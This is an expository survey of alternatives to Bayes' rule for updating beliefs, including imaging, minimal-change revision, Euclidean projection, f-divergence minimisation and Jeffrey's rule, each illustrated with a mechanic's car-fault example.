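# Belief updating rules other than Bayes' rule that take no account of the decision: minimal revision, projection and paradigm shifts

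## Bayes' rule, its gaps, and rules that ignore what is at stake

Belief updating means revising an agent's probabilities in light of new information. An updating rule takes the agent's earlier probabilities (the prior) and what it has learned, and gives its new probabilities (the posterior). Bayes' rule is the standard updating rule in statistics, economics and much of philosophy, but economists and philosophers have also developed alternatives. Under some of them, the agent moves to the permitted belief nearest its old one. Under others, an agent that meets a big enough surprise replaces its prior with a different one, much as a science might change its paradigm. Like Bayes' rule, these alternatives give a posterior that does not depend on what the agent wants or on the choices it faces.

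### The rule, with an example

Formal models start from a list of states. A state is a full description of how things might be, and an event is a set of states. For example, a mechanic has a car that won't start. She is sure that the cause is a flat battery (s1), a failed starter motor (s2) or a broken fuel pump (s3), and her prior probabilities are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. She tests the battery and finds nothing wrong with it, so she learns the event {s2, s3}.

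Bayes' rule gives every state outside the event E a probability of zero and scales up the rest in proportion. With μ for the prior:

μ(s | E) = μ(s) / μ(E), for each state s in E

The event {s2, s3} had a prior probability of 0.40, so the starter motor's probability rises to 0.35/0.40 = 0.875 and the pump's to 0.05/0.40 = 0.125. The starter was seven times as likely as the pump before the test and still is. The numbers, but not the mechanic, come from *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023), which uses them to compare one rule with another. Had she learned {s1, s2} instead, the same calculation would give 0.63 for s1 and 0.37 for s2, and {s1, s3} would give 0.92 for s1 and 0.08 for s3.

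Most information does not rule out any possibility. Suppose the car makes a clicking noise when she turns the key, and that a car does this half the time with a flat battery, 80% of the time with a failed starter and 10% of the time with a broken pump. She multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood, which gives 0.300, 0.280 and 0.005, and rescales so that the results sum to one: 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01. Theorists call such a table of likelihoods an experiment, or signal structure. Updating on a signal needs no new rule, because if each state describes both the fault and the noise, hearing the click is an ordinary event, the set of all states in which the car clicks.

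### From choices to beliefs, and from two axioms to Bayes' rule

Decision theorists can't observe a person's probabilities directly, so they infer them from her choices. They describe each option as an act, a list of what it yields in each state. Replacing the starter motor is an act that yields a working car in s2 and a wasted afternoon otherwise. An agent who maximises expected utility ranks acts by their utilities weighted by the probabilities of the states. If the mechanic can choose between a prize she wins if the starter is the cause and a ticket that wins the same prize with a known chance p, her probability for s2 is the value of p at which she is indifferent between them. That value is 0.35 before the battery test and, if she follows Bayes' rule, 0.875 afterwards.

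Dominiak and colleagues start from data of this kind, with one ranking of acts before any news and another for each event the agent might learn. They assume that news never changes how the agent ranks lotteries with known odds, so any change in how the agent ranks acts must come from a change in belief.

Two axioms about these rankings matter for everything that follows. Consequentialism requires that, after learning E, only what happens in states of E affects choice. Once the mechanic knows the battery is good, two repair contracts that differ only in what they pay for a flat battery are worth the same to her. Dynamic consistency requires that the choice made after learning E match the plan made for E beforehand. As the economist Galanis puts it, a plan that was optimal at the outset stays optimal at every later period, however the information arrives.

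Dynamic consistency and consequentialism together force Bayes' rule on an expected-utility maximiser, as the mechanic's example illustrates. Suppose one bet yields 7 units of utility if the pump is broken, another yields 1 unit if the starter has failed, and both yield the same amount if the battery is flat. Before the test, the battery term is the same for both bets and cancels out, leaving 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 for the pump bet and 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 for the starter bet, so she is indifferent. By dynamic consistency she must still be indifferent after learning {s2, s3}, so her new probability for the starter must be seven times her new probability for the pump. By consequentialism she now gives the battery no probability, so the other two must sum to one, which makes them 0.875 for the starter and 0.125 for the pump. The same argument applies to any two states in any event with positive prior probability,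 so updating leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged.

Suppose instead that she arrives at probabilities of 2/3 for the starter and 1/3 for the pump. Dominiak and colleagues regard this as a plausible reaction, since she had thought a good battery rather unlikely and finding one may have shaken her confidence in the old odds. Suppose also that the starter bet is tripled to 3 units. Before the test it was worth 1.05 and the pump bet 0.35, so she planned to take the starter bet if the battery proved good. After the test the starter bet is worth 2 and the pump bet 7/3, so she switches to the pump bet, even though her plan had already allowed for this test result.

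Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derived expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms on conditional choice. He also proved relations between the two and dynamic consistency that others had used without proof in a fully subjective setting. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, credit him with the earliest formalisation and give a short proof for signals. Their version shows that an agent who satisfies dynamic consistency updates by Bayes' rule on some experiment, and that her choices reveal which one, but it need not be the experiment described to her. For example, a mechanic who reads too much into a clicking noise, judged by textbook frequencies, may simply have different beliefs about how often cars click.

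Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, collect the usual reasons for accepting dynamic consistency. An agent without it can end up with an outcome that is worse in every state than another she could have had. She may also prefer not to receive relevant information, because she foresees acting on it in a way she now dislikes. The Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money for certain, is the basis of a related argument. These reasons concern planning and its consequences, so someone who only wants to describe how people revise their beliefs can accept them all and still look for another rule.

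### The two gaps

Suppose the mechanic had ruled out the pump from the start, with a prior of 0.60, 0.40 and 0. She tests the battery and the starter, and both work. This is a null event, meaning one with prior probability zero, so Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero and gives no posterior. Dynamic consistency doesn't help either, because it ties later choices to earlier plans, and she was indifferent beforehand among all plans for a case to which she gave zero probability. Dominiak and colleagues call this gap "a major drawback of the standard model".

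This problem is common in game theory. In an equilibrium, players give zero probability to moves that nobody is supposed to make, yet whether the equilibrium holds may depend on what they would believe if somebody made one. This led to several rules for updating on events with zero probability, the best known being the conditional probability systems of the economist Roger Myerson.

One way to avoid the problem is never to give anything a probability of zero, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule. *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017) describes a case where nobody could have followed this rule, the discovery of a new mineral that was not on anyone's list of possibilities. The paper also reports a crime-solving test in which participants gave probabilities as clues came in. In 20% of cases they went from zero to high confidence in a single step.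 Some of those people probably wrote zero to mean "very unlikely", in which case Bayes' rule does apply, but only very strong clues would justify such a jump. To go from 0.001 to 0.8, a clue has to be about 4,000 times as probable if the suspect is guilty as if not.

The other gap is descriptive, because people often depart from Bayes' rule even where it has an answer. Their errors tend to go in particular directions, and Benjamin (2018) reviews decades of evidence for this in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*. Some of the errors are crude. Psychologists in the 1980s and 1990s noticed that people who learn something about one hypothesis tend to adjust that hypothesis and leave the others alone. The mechanic would rule out the battery and leave the other probabilities at 0.35 and 0.05, which sum to 0.40 instead of 1. Other errors show up only in careful measurement. Aydogan,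 Baillon and colleagues (2025) inferred from people's choices how they had processed a series of signals. They found that their subjects misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their priors and acted as if they had missed 28% of all signals. Economists can write such regular errors into a formula, and several of the alternatives to Bayes' rule began that way.

Bayes' rule is also hard to apply when information comes as a bare statement, such as "the starter is more likely than the battery", and the agent doesn't know the data-generating process, the mechanism that decides which statements she hears in which state. She could treat the statement as a signal and apply Bayes' rule, but she would have to supply the likelihoods herself, and by choosing them suitably she can reach almost any conclusion. For example, she can move from (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) to (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) by supposing that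 she would hear the statement with probability 0.033 if the battery is flat, 0.114 if the starter has failed and 0.8 if the pump is broken. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) shows more generally that when the source is unknown, Bayes' rule puts essentially no restriction on how anyone should respond, so the alternative rules have no definite Bayesian answer to compete with.

### What it means for a rule to ignore the decision

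We write the posterior as ρ(μ, I), where μ is the prior and I is the information, which may be an event, a signal with its likelihoods or a looser statement. A rule is independent of the decision problem if μ and I alone determine the posterior. The options on offer, the utilities of their outcomes and any plan the agent made beforehand then have no effect. For example, the mechanic reaches a posterior of 0.875 whether she is about to order a part, bet with a colleague or go home.

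The definition concerns beliefs only. Stakes still affect the agent's choice, because she multiplies the new probabilities by utilities. She may well replace a pump that has a 12.5% chance of being at fault if a breakdown on the motorway would be bad enough. A rule can also be independent without being sensible. The mechanic who goes to 2/3 and 1/3 breaks dynamic consistency, but her rule is independent as long as she would update the same way whatever her options were.

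A rule that takes no account of the decision can still have parameters that differ from person to person. In the inertial updating model of Dominiak and colleagues, each agent has her own notion of the distance between beliefs, so two agents with the same prior and the same news can reach different beliefs. The rule depends on the decision only if an agent's notion of distance changes with her options or payoffs.

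A theorist can use choices as evidence of beliefs even when the updating rule takes no account of the decision. Dominiak and colleagues state all their axioms in terms of preferences over acts, and utilities appear throughout their proofs, but the preferences serve to measure beliefs. If the prize in the mechanic's bet changes from money to a holiday, the measured belief is still 0.875 under a rule that is independent of the decision, but it may change under the rules described next.

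### Beliefs that follow the payoffs

Motivated beliefs contrast most plainly with rules that ignore what is at stake, because the agent believes what it gains from believing. In Dominiak and colleagues' formula for such beliefs, the agent adds weight to a favoured state and then applies Bayes' rule to the resulting weights. If the car's owner has the mechanic's prior and a warranty that covers only the fuel pump, he wants the pump to be at fault, so he adds a weight of 1 to s3 and the weights become 0.60, 0.35 and 1.05. On learning {s2, s3} he puts 1.05/1.40 = 0.75 on the pump, where Bayes' rule gives 0.125. On learning {s1, s3} he puts 0.64 on it. The added weight has less effect there because he had given that event a higher prior probability. After {s1, s2}, which excludes the pump, his beliefs match Bayes' rule exactly.

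If the warranty instead covers the starter motor and not the pump, and the extra weight moves with his interests, the same news leads him to put 1.35/1.40, or about 0.96, on the starter. His prior and information are the same but his posterior is different, so the rule depends on the decision problem. If the extra weight stayed on the pump whatever the warranty covered, the same formula would count as independent of the decision problem. We can tell the two cases apart only by observing him under different warranties.

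### Updating that keeps to the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff arrive at dependence from the opposite direction, by requiring dynamic consistency. Their agents face ambiguity, meaning that they have no single prior. For example, an agent knows that an urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red and yellow in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, but prefer a bet on red or yellow to a bet on black or yellow, a pattern that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. They choose the bet with known odds each time, and no single probability for red can explain both choices.

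A set of priors can produce a preference for betting on black over red and on red-or-yellow over black-or-yellow. Suppose black has probability 1/3, red has any probability from 1/4 to 5/12, and yellow has the rest. If the agent values each bet at its lowest expected value over the set, black is worth 1/3 and red 1/4, while red-or-yellow is worth 2/3 and black-or-yellow 7/12.

Next, someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The natural response is to apply Bayes' rule to every prior in the set, which puts the probability of black between 4/9 and 4/7. The bet on black is then worth 4/9 and the bet on red 3/7, so the agent prefers black. She had planned to choose black in the first pair of bets but red in the second, so she breaks her second plan. Any rule that makes her new preferences depend only on her old ones and on the event has the same problem. With yellow ruled out,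 both pairs offer the same choice between black and red, so she must choose the same way in both and break one of her plans.

Hanany and Klibanoff let the agent stick to her plans, but their update depends on the decision problem. She updates only the priors that support her earlier choice, so the set of priors she keeps differs between the two problems.

| | Plan before the draw | Chance of black, all priors updated | Chance of black, Hanany and Klibanoff | The same, with a hedge on offer |
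|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black or on red | black | 4/9 to 4/7 | 1/2 to 4/7 | 19/36 to 4/7 |
| Same bets, yellow also wins | red | 4/9 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 1/2 | 4/9 to 17/36 |

The last two columns give the widest ranges that dynamic consistency permits. In the fourth column, both ranges contain 1/2, so an agent could use that value in both problems without taking the options into account. Adding the hedge, which pays 19/36 on either black or red, rules this out. The hedge isn't attractive enough to change either plan, but when it is available the two ranges have no value in common.

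The general results fit the example. Among agents who maximise expected utility with a single prior, Bayes' rule is the only rule that satisfies dynamic consistency and doesn't vary with the feasible options. Among agents who evaluate acts by the worst case over a set of priors, no rule in the wide family that Hanany and Klibanoff consider does both for every agent. Even so, the rule need not depend on which of several equally good plans the agent picked, and it can ignore options that are clearly worse than others on the event she has learned.

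In a follow-up, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2008) extended the approach to a much wider class of preferences. In one example, the urn has 90 balls, 30 of them black, and the agent thinks it equally likely that 20 or 40 of the rest are red. After she hears "not yellow", Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.417 to the urn with 20 red balls. With a moderate dislike of ambiguity, their agent gives it 0.459 if she had planned to bet on black and 0.376 if she had planned to bet on red or yellow. They defend this by noting that she would pick such a rule if she had to commit to one in advance. That is a good argument about which rule serves her plans, but the rule is harder to accept as an account of what she has learned about the urn, since the announcement was the same both times.

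### Where the alternatives sit

Ortoleva (2024), in *Alternatives to Bayesian Updating*, sorts departures from Bayes' rule by their cause. Some come from a bias toward a heuristic or a mistake. Grether's rule, which exaggerates or mutes the prior and the likelihood by raising each to a power, fits most easily there. Others arise when agents question the prior they started with, as in Ortoleva's own hypothesis-testing model. A third group are the best response to limits on perception, cognition or memory. These can fall on either side of the distinction between rules that ignore the stakes and rules that respond to them, because how much attention a question deserves may depend on the stakes. The rest of his list consists of motivated beliefs, distance minimisation and rules for null events.

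In distance minimisation, which includes projection and inertial updating, the agent adopts the nearest belief that the news permits. It does not require dynamic consistency. Inertial updating keeps consequentialism and adds the axiom of dynamic coherence, which rules out circular reactions to information and, unlike dynamic consistency, also constrains beliefs after null events. Noor and Yang treat separately the models in which information takes an unusual form, such as a comparison of likelihoods or a set of permitted distributions. In their own model, the agent is still a Bayesian but doubts the source.

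When the evidence is a plain event, every rule that ignores the payoffs has to reassign the probability of the possibilities that the event rules out. If the mechanic finds that the battery works, the 0.60 probability of a flat battery must move to the other faults. Bayes' rule moves 0.525 of it to the starter motor and 0.075 to the pump, in proportion to their earlier probabilities, regardless of whether a flat battery is more like one of these faults than the other.

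## Moving probability to the most similar remaining states

A rule called imaging moves all the probability of a ruled-out state to the remaining state most like it, and the remaining states keep the probability they already had. Suppose the mechanic thinks a broken fuel pump is more like a flat battery than a failed starter is, because pumps and batteries both tend to give some warning before they fail. On learning {s2, s3}, she moves the battery's 0.60 to the pump, so the starter stays at 0.35 and the pump rises to 0.65. Bayes' rule keeps the starter seven times as likely as the pump, but imaging makes the pump nearly twice as likely as the starter.

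The philosopher David Lewis published this rule, called imaging, in 1976. His example has three possible worlds, or states, each with probability 1/3. If the news excludes the third, Bayes' rule gives the other two 1/2 each. Imaging moves the third world's 1/3 to whichever of the other two is more similar to it, so that one rises to 2/3 and the other stays at 1/3.

Lewis's rule needs a single nearest survivor for every excluded state. In 1988 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors dropped this requirement and let an excluded state divide its probability among several survivors, in shares that, according to *About Updating* (2013), should somehow reflect closeness. For each state t in the event E, the posterior is

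ρ(t) = μ(t) + Σ μ(s) × λ(s, t), summing over the excluded states s

where λ(s, t) is the share of s's probability that goes to t. In the version in *Revising Incompletely Specified Convex Probabilistic Belief Bases* (2016), survivors that are equally close get equal shares. A mechanic who finds the starter and the pump equally like the battery would therefore add 0.30 to each and reach 0.65 and 0.35.

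Bayes' rule fits the same formula, with shares λ(s, t) = μ(t)/μ(E). *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) gives a general scheme of this kind, with Bayes' rule, Lewis's imaging and Gärdenfors's version as special cases. The rules differ only in how they set the shares. Bayes' rule uses the prior probabilities of the remaining states, while imaging uses their similarity to the eliminated state.

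### Supposing and learning

Lewis devised imaging to answer a question about conditional sentences. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proposed that "if A, then C" is true when the smallest change that would make A true would also make C true. He conjectured that the probability of such a sentence equals the probability of C after a Bayesian update on A.

Lewis proved that no conditional "if A, then C" can have a probability equal to the probability of C given A for every prior, except in a language too poor to describe three mutually exclusive possibilities. If one had, its probability would be 1 after an update on C, since the probability of C given A and C is 1, and 0 after an update on not-C. Weighting these values by the probabilities of C and not-C gives the conditional a probability of P(C). The probability of C given A would then always equal the probability of C, so nothing could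 ever be evidence for anything else. This is false for a fair die, where the probability of a six is 1/6, but 1/3 given an even number.

Lewis showed that the probability of a Stalnaker conditional always equals the probability that its consequent receives after imaging on its antecedent. Suppose the car's owner asks whether it would have started if he had kept the battery charged. To answer, the mechanic needs a fourth state, s0, in which nothing is wrong with the car. Its prior is zero, because the car won't start. If the battery is flat, the nearest state with a charged battery is s0, so the conditional "if the battery had been charged, the car would have started" is true. If the fault lies in the starter or the pump, the battery is already charged and the car still doesn't start, so the conditional is false. Its probability is therefore the probability of a flat battery, 0.60, which is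 also what s0 receives when she images on a charged battery. Lewis also showed that any method of revising probabilities that matches some conditional in this way must be imaging.

*Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* proves that when a state's probability is split among several nearest states, the conditional's probability can be lower than the updated probability of C, but never higher. If 0.45 of the battery state's probability went to s0 and 0.15 to another fault, the owner's sentence would be false in the battery state, because the car has to start in all the nearest states for the sentence to be true. The sentence would have probability zero, while the updated probability of starting would be 0.45.

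Learning that the battery is charged differs from supposing it. The car still won't start, so Bayes' rule leaves s0 at zero and puts the starter at 0.875. If the mechanic imaged on this news, she would be 60% confident that nothing was wrong with a car she had just failed to start. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates supposing with bank bailouts. If the government hadn't bailed out the banks, some of them would probably have gone bankrupt. But someone who learned that there had been no bailout, and could see that the banks were still open, would conclude that they hadn't needed one.

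Imaging also suits cases where someone actually changes the state. If the mechanic fits a new battery, her probability should be 0.60 that the car will now start, 0.35 that the starter is faulty and 0.05 that the pump is. If she then turns the key and nothing happens, Bayes' rule gives 0.875 for the starter and 0.125 for the pump, the same probabilities she would have reached by testing the old battery and finding it sound.

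### What counts as a minimal change

Both rules can claim to change the agent's beliefs as little as possible. This principle comes from belief revision theory, which studies changes in the set of sentences an agent accepts, usually without probabilities. The theory's dominant model, AGM, dates from 1985 and is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes the principle as giving up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible.

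Even without probabilities, theorists disagree about what this requires. One AGM postulate, recovery, implies that an agent who drops a belief and later regains it gets back everything she lost along with it. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and believes it. She then finds out the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery would restore her beliefs in both the son and the daughter, though her only evidence for either was the novel.

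Lewis distinguished two senses in which a revision of probabilities can be minimal. Imaging avoids moving probability unnecessarily to dissimilar states, whereas Bayes' rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining states. In the mechanic's case, Bayes' rule moves most of the 0.60 to the fault she considers less like a flat battery, and imaging reverses the old odds. To choose between the rules on grounds of minimal change, we must first specify which change to minimize. Some specifications lead to Bayes' rule. For example, *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* derives it, under suitable conditions, from minimal changes in the preferences of an agent with a single prior.

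### Similarity as distance between characteristics

*A Model of Minimal Probabilistic Belief Revision* (Perea, 2005) represents similarity between states geometrically. Each state has a vector of characteristics, a list of numbers describing it. Suppose the mechanic scores each fault on how much warning it gives and how much cold weather contributes to it. She gives the starter (0, 0), the pump (4, 0) and the battery (3, 3).

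Each belief then has an expected vector, the average of the states' vectors weighted by their probabilities. For her prior, this is 0.60 × (3, 3) + 0.35 × (0, 0) + 0.05 × (4, 0) = (2.0, 1.8). After the test she may hold only beliefs that give the pump some probability q and the starter the rest, so their expected vectors are (4q, 0). The closest of these to (2.0, 1.8) in straight-line distance is (2, 0), so q = 0.5. In effect, she has moved three quarters of the battery's probability to the pump and one quarter to the starter, because (3, 3) lies directly above the point three quarters of the way from the starter to the pump.

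| Rule | Starter's share of the 0.60 | Pump's share of the 0.60 | Starter after the test | Pump after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.525 | 0.075 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Lewis, pump most like battery | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Gärdenfors, equal shares | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Perea, scores above | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If each state is its own characteristic, so that the vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), Perea's rule becomes Euclidean projection and gives the third row.

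Perea proved that an agent revises in this way, for some suitable choice of vectors, exactly when her revisions satisfy three axioms. The first is linearity. When the news leaves only a and b, c's probability must be split between them in the same proportions however probable c was. This rules out an agent who splits small amounts evenly but gives large ones to one preferred state. In the geometric rule, the split depends only on the positions of the three states, so a quarter of the battery's probability goes to the starter whatever the prior. Under Bayes' rule, the split changes with the prior. It was seven to one in the earlier example, but it would be equal if the prior were 0.30 for the battery and 0.35 for each of the other two faults.

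Transitivity requires that a belief equally similar to a and b, and equally similar to b and c, also be equally similar to a and c. In the geometry, a belief is equally similar to a and b if learning {a, b} would lead to even odds. With the mechanic's scores, a belief that is equally similar to all three faults gives 1/3 to the battery, 5/12 to the starter and 1/4 to the pump, and ruling out any one fault leaves the other two at even odds. Under the same scores, three quarters of the battery's probability goes to the pump when the battery is ruled out, and two thirds of the pump's goes to the battery when the pump is ruled out. Given those two splits, transitivity requires that 40% of the starter's probability go to the battery and 60% to the pump when the starter is ruled out.

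The last axiom, information-order independence, requires that the final belief not depend on how information arrives. Lewis's rule can break it. Suppose the list also includes a blown fuse, and the priors are 0.60 for the battery, 0.30 for the starter, 0.05 for the pump and 0.05 for the fuse. The fuse and the starter are most like each other, while the battery is most like the fuse, then the pump. If the mechanic clears the fuse first, its 0.05 goes to the starter. When she then clears the battery, its 0.60 goes to the pump, which ends at 0.65. If she clears the battery first, its 0.60 goes to the fuse. Clearing the fuse then sends 0.65 to the starter, which ends at 0.95 and leaves the pump at 0.05. The two orders give opposite conclusions because the rule moves all of the fuse's probability to the starter, including the part that came from the battery. Perea's agents satisfy the axiom because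 projecting a point onto a plane and then onto a line in that plane gives the same result as projecting it directly onto the line. Bayes' rule also satisfies the axiom.

Perea's theorem restricts which scores can be used. A perpendicular dropped from any permitted point onto the beliefs for an event must land among those beliefs, which for three states means that their triangle has no obtuse angle. If the battery scored 6 for warning, the prior's expected vector would be (3.8, 1.8) and the nearest belief would put 0.95 on the pump. The starter's probability would fall from 0.35 to 0.05, even though the news only ruled out the battery.

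### Where the similarity judgments come from

Perea's theorem lets an observer infer the similarities between states from how an agent revises her beliefs. If the observer knows how she would revise each belief after each event, and the axioms hold, the observer can construct vectors that reproduce her revisions. Other models assume a measure of similarity from the start. Computer scientists often measure the distance between two states by counting the basic facts on which they differ.

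For Lewis, similarity is an overall resemblance between worlds that weighs agreement in the laws of nature against agreement in particular facts. He allows that a world with a small breach of the laws may be closer to the actual world than one without, if its history matches exactly for longer. Formally, he requires only that any two worlds be comparable in closeness to the actual world, with ties allowed, and that the actual world be closer to itself than any other world is. He doesn't assume that there is always a closest world, or that there is only one, and he later accepted "blurred" images that divide a world's probability among several others. Critics of imaging have mostly attacked this notion of closeness, according to *About Updating*.

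None of these versions takes account of the decision, as long as the similarities don't depend on it. If the mechanic judged how similar two faults are by what this customer would pay to repair them, her posterior would depend on what is at stake for the customer.

### Imaging as a response to evidence

The main objection to imaging as a rule for learning is that it can favour one hypothesis over another when the evidence doesn't. The battery was going to pass its test whether the starter or the pump was to blame, so the result can't favour either. Imaging nevertheless moves the mechanic's odds from seven to one for the starter to nearly two to one for the pump. Lewis did not recommend imaging for learning. He wrote that if you really came to believe the antecedent, you should revise by Bayes' rule where possible, and that the reasons for doing so are "equally reasons against responding by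 imaging instead".

Imaging can go badly wrong, as shown by an example that Rens (2016), in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*, takes from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. You believe that a beaker contains acid, and you dip in litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in a base. It turns blue, so you should conclude that the beaker never held an acid. Boutilier used the example to criticize a rule by Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon for updating beliefs on news that the world has changed. As *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* explains, their rule replaces each world the agent considers possible with the nearest worlds that fit the news, much as imaging does with probabilities. Under this rule, you must conclude that the test failed or that somebody switched the contents.

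Suppose you give probability 0.89 to acid and red paper, 0.01 to acid and faulty blue paper, and 0.10 to a base and blue paper, and then you see that the paper is blue. Bayes' rule gives the base a probability of 0.10/0.11, or about 0.91. Imaging moves the 0.89 to the most similar state with blue paper, in which the beaker still holds acid and the paper is faulty, so the probability of acid stays at 0.90.

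One reply is that Gärdenfors's shares need not follow resemblance so crudely. Gärdenfors held that his generalised imaging and Bayesian updating were fundamentally incompatible, but *The Probability of a Possibility* (2013) gives a method of revision, based on counterfactual probabilities, that covers both. Loosening the shares in this way answers the objection but gives up most of what imaging predicts. If the shares can be anything, the mechanic's probability for the starter can end up anywhere from 0.35 to 0.95, and the only restriction left is that no remaining state loses probability.

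Another reply is that similarity may carry information that the prior left out. Perhaps the mechanic settled on the battery because the car had been getting harder to start for weeks, and only after the test does she notice that a dying pump would explain this too. Moving probability to the pump is then sensible. But if she had considered this from the start, her prior for the pump would have been higher and Bayes' rule would have worked well. So the reply helps to explain why people with hasty priors might revise by similarity, but it gives no reason to do so to anyone whose prior already reflects all she knows.

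The objection does not apply to null events, because the remaining states have no prior odds to preserve. *Revising Incompletely Specified Convex Probabilistic Belief Bases* points out that imaging still gives new probabilities in this case. If the mechanic had been certain that the battery was flat and then found it working perfectly, Lewis's rule would make her certain that the pump was at fault. Perea's rule, with the scores above, would assign 0.75 to the pump and 0.25 to the starter.

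## Projecting the prior onto the evidence

Perea's rule needs a vector of characteristics for every state. A simpler approach is to measure the distance between the beliefs themselves, so the mechanic needs only her prior and a formula for distance. With three states, her possible beliefs form a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty in one fault, and the more probability a belief gives to a fault, the further it lies from the edge opposite that fault's corner. Her prior of (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) lies inside the triangle, close to the edge that joins the battery and starter corners.

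Learning {s2, s3} rules out every belief that gives the battery some probability, so the updated belief must lie on the edge between the starter and pump corners. The line from the battery corner through the prior meets this edge at (0, 0.875, 0.125). This is the answer Bayes' rule gives, because the ratio of the starter's probability to the pump's is the same all along the line. The perpendicular from the prior meets the edge at (0, 0.65, 0.35), the nearest point in straight-line distance. This is Euclidean projection, the case of Perea's rule in which each state is its own characteristic. Bayes' rule also finds the nearest point, but by a different measure of distance.

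### Two kinds of distance

Euclidean projection minimises the sum of the squared changes in probability. The battery's change is the same for every belief on the edge, so only the changes in the starter and the pump matter. If one of them had gained more than the other, moving a little probability from the larger gain to the smaller would reduce the sum of squares. At the minimum all the gains are therefore equal, and each state in E receives

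(1 − μ(E)) / (number of states in E)

For the mechanic this is 0.60/2 = 0.30, the same shares as in Gärdenfors's imaging when both faults are equally like the battery.

An f-divergence compares beliefs by ratios instead. It takes a strictly convex function f with f(1) = 0 and computes

d(π) = Σ μ(s) × f(π(s)/μ(s)), summing over all states s

where π is the candidate belief. One example is the chi-squared divergence, with f(x) = (x − 1)². It equals the sum of squared changes with each square divided by the state's prior probability, so a given change costs more in an improbable state. Adding 0.30 to each fault costs 0.09/0.35 + 0.09/0.05, or about 2.06. Adding the Bayesian amounts of 0.525 and 0.075 costs only 0.90. Under the Euclidean measure the ranking is reversed, with 0.18 for the equal gains and 0.28 for the Bayesian ones.

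The same reasoning covers every f-divergence. Moving a little probability from state a to state b changes the divergence in proportion to f′(π(b)/μ(b)) − f′(π(a)/μ(a)), where f′ is the slope of f. Because f is strictly convex, its slope rises with the ratio of new to old probability, so moving a little probability from a state with a higher ratio to one with a lower ratio reduces the divergence. At the minimum, all states in E therefore have the same ratio. Since the new probabilities must sum to one, that ratio is 1/μ(E), or 2.5 for the mechanic, which is Bayes' rule. Dominiak and colleagues prove this for all events with positive prior probability.

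Prior-first KL divergence, a well-known member of the class, needs a repair before it can be used here. It uses f(x) = −ln x, which is infinite at zero. Every belief on the edge gives the battery zero probability, so all of them are infinitely far from the prior and none is nearest. Posterior-first KL avoids this problem because it weights each log ratio by the new probability, so a state with a new probability of zero contributes nothing. By this measure, the Bayesian posterior is ln 2.5, or about 0.92, from the prior.

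Dominiak and colleagues repair the prior-first version by replacing ln x with ln(αx + β), where α and β are positive. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, the battery contributes 2.76 instead of infinity. This amount is the same for every belief on the edge, so it doesn't affect which is nearest. *Inertial Updating with General Information* drops the excluded states from the sum, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and subtracts the number of states that the belief still allows. A belief that allows more states is then always nearer than one that allows fewer, and beliefs that allow the same states keep their usual ranking. Both repairs lead to Bayes' rule.

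Euclidean projection needs no modification, and it also gives an answer after events with zero prior probability. If the mechanic had been certain that the battery was at fault and then found it working, she would give the starter and the pump 0.50 each. Dominiak and colleagues point out two further similarities to experimental subjects, who tend to give prior odds too little weight and to drift toward uniform distributions.

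Equal gains have an obvious weakness as a guide to what she should believe, however, because they depend on how finely she has divided the possibilities. Suppose her list splits the pump into a burnt-out motor and a blocked filter, each with a prior of 0.025. When the battery passes its test, each of the three remaining faults gains 0.20, so the pump ends with 0.45 instead of 0.35, although she has learned nothing more about it. Bayes' rule gives the pump 0.125 with either list.

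### Evidence that is less than certain

Suppose the screen on the battery tester is cracked, and the mechanic is only 80% sure that it shows "good". In the triangle, her new belief must lie on the line where {s2, s3} has a total probability of 0.8. This line is parallel to the edge where the total is 1, which applies when she is sure of the reading.

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed what has become the standard rule for such cases. Jeffrey's rule gives E its new probability q and divides it among the states of E in proportion to their priors. It does the same with the remaining 1 − q outside E:

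ρ(s) = q × μ(s)/μ(E) for s in E, and (1 − q) × μ(s)/(1 − μ(E)) for s outside E

The mechanic arrives at (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), and the starter is still seven times as likely as the pump. When q = 1, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, state the condition under which Jeffrey's rule is valid. The new information may change the probabilities of E and its complement, but it must not change any probability conditional on either of them. This condition, which philosophers call rigidity, would fail if the mechanic smelled petrol while squinting at the screen, because the smell is evidence for the pump over the starter.

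Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) prove in *Learning From Conditionals* that minimising any f-divergence gives Jeffrey's rule for evidence of this form. The reasoning is the same as for plain events, applied separately inside and outside E. Minimising straight-line distance gives a different answer, as Naudts (2019) also found in *Update of prior probabilities by minimal divergence* when he compared a quadratic measure with the Hellinger distance, which is an f-divergence. Projection adds (0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.20 to the probability of each of the two faults in E, so the mechanic's new probabilities are (0.20, 0.55, 0.25).

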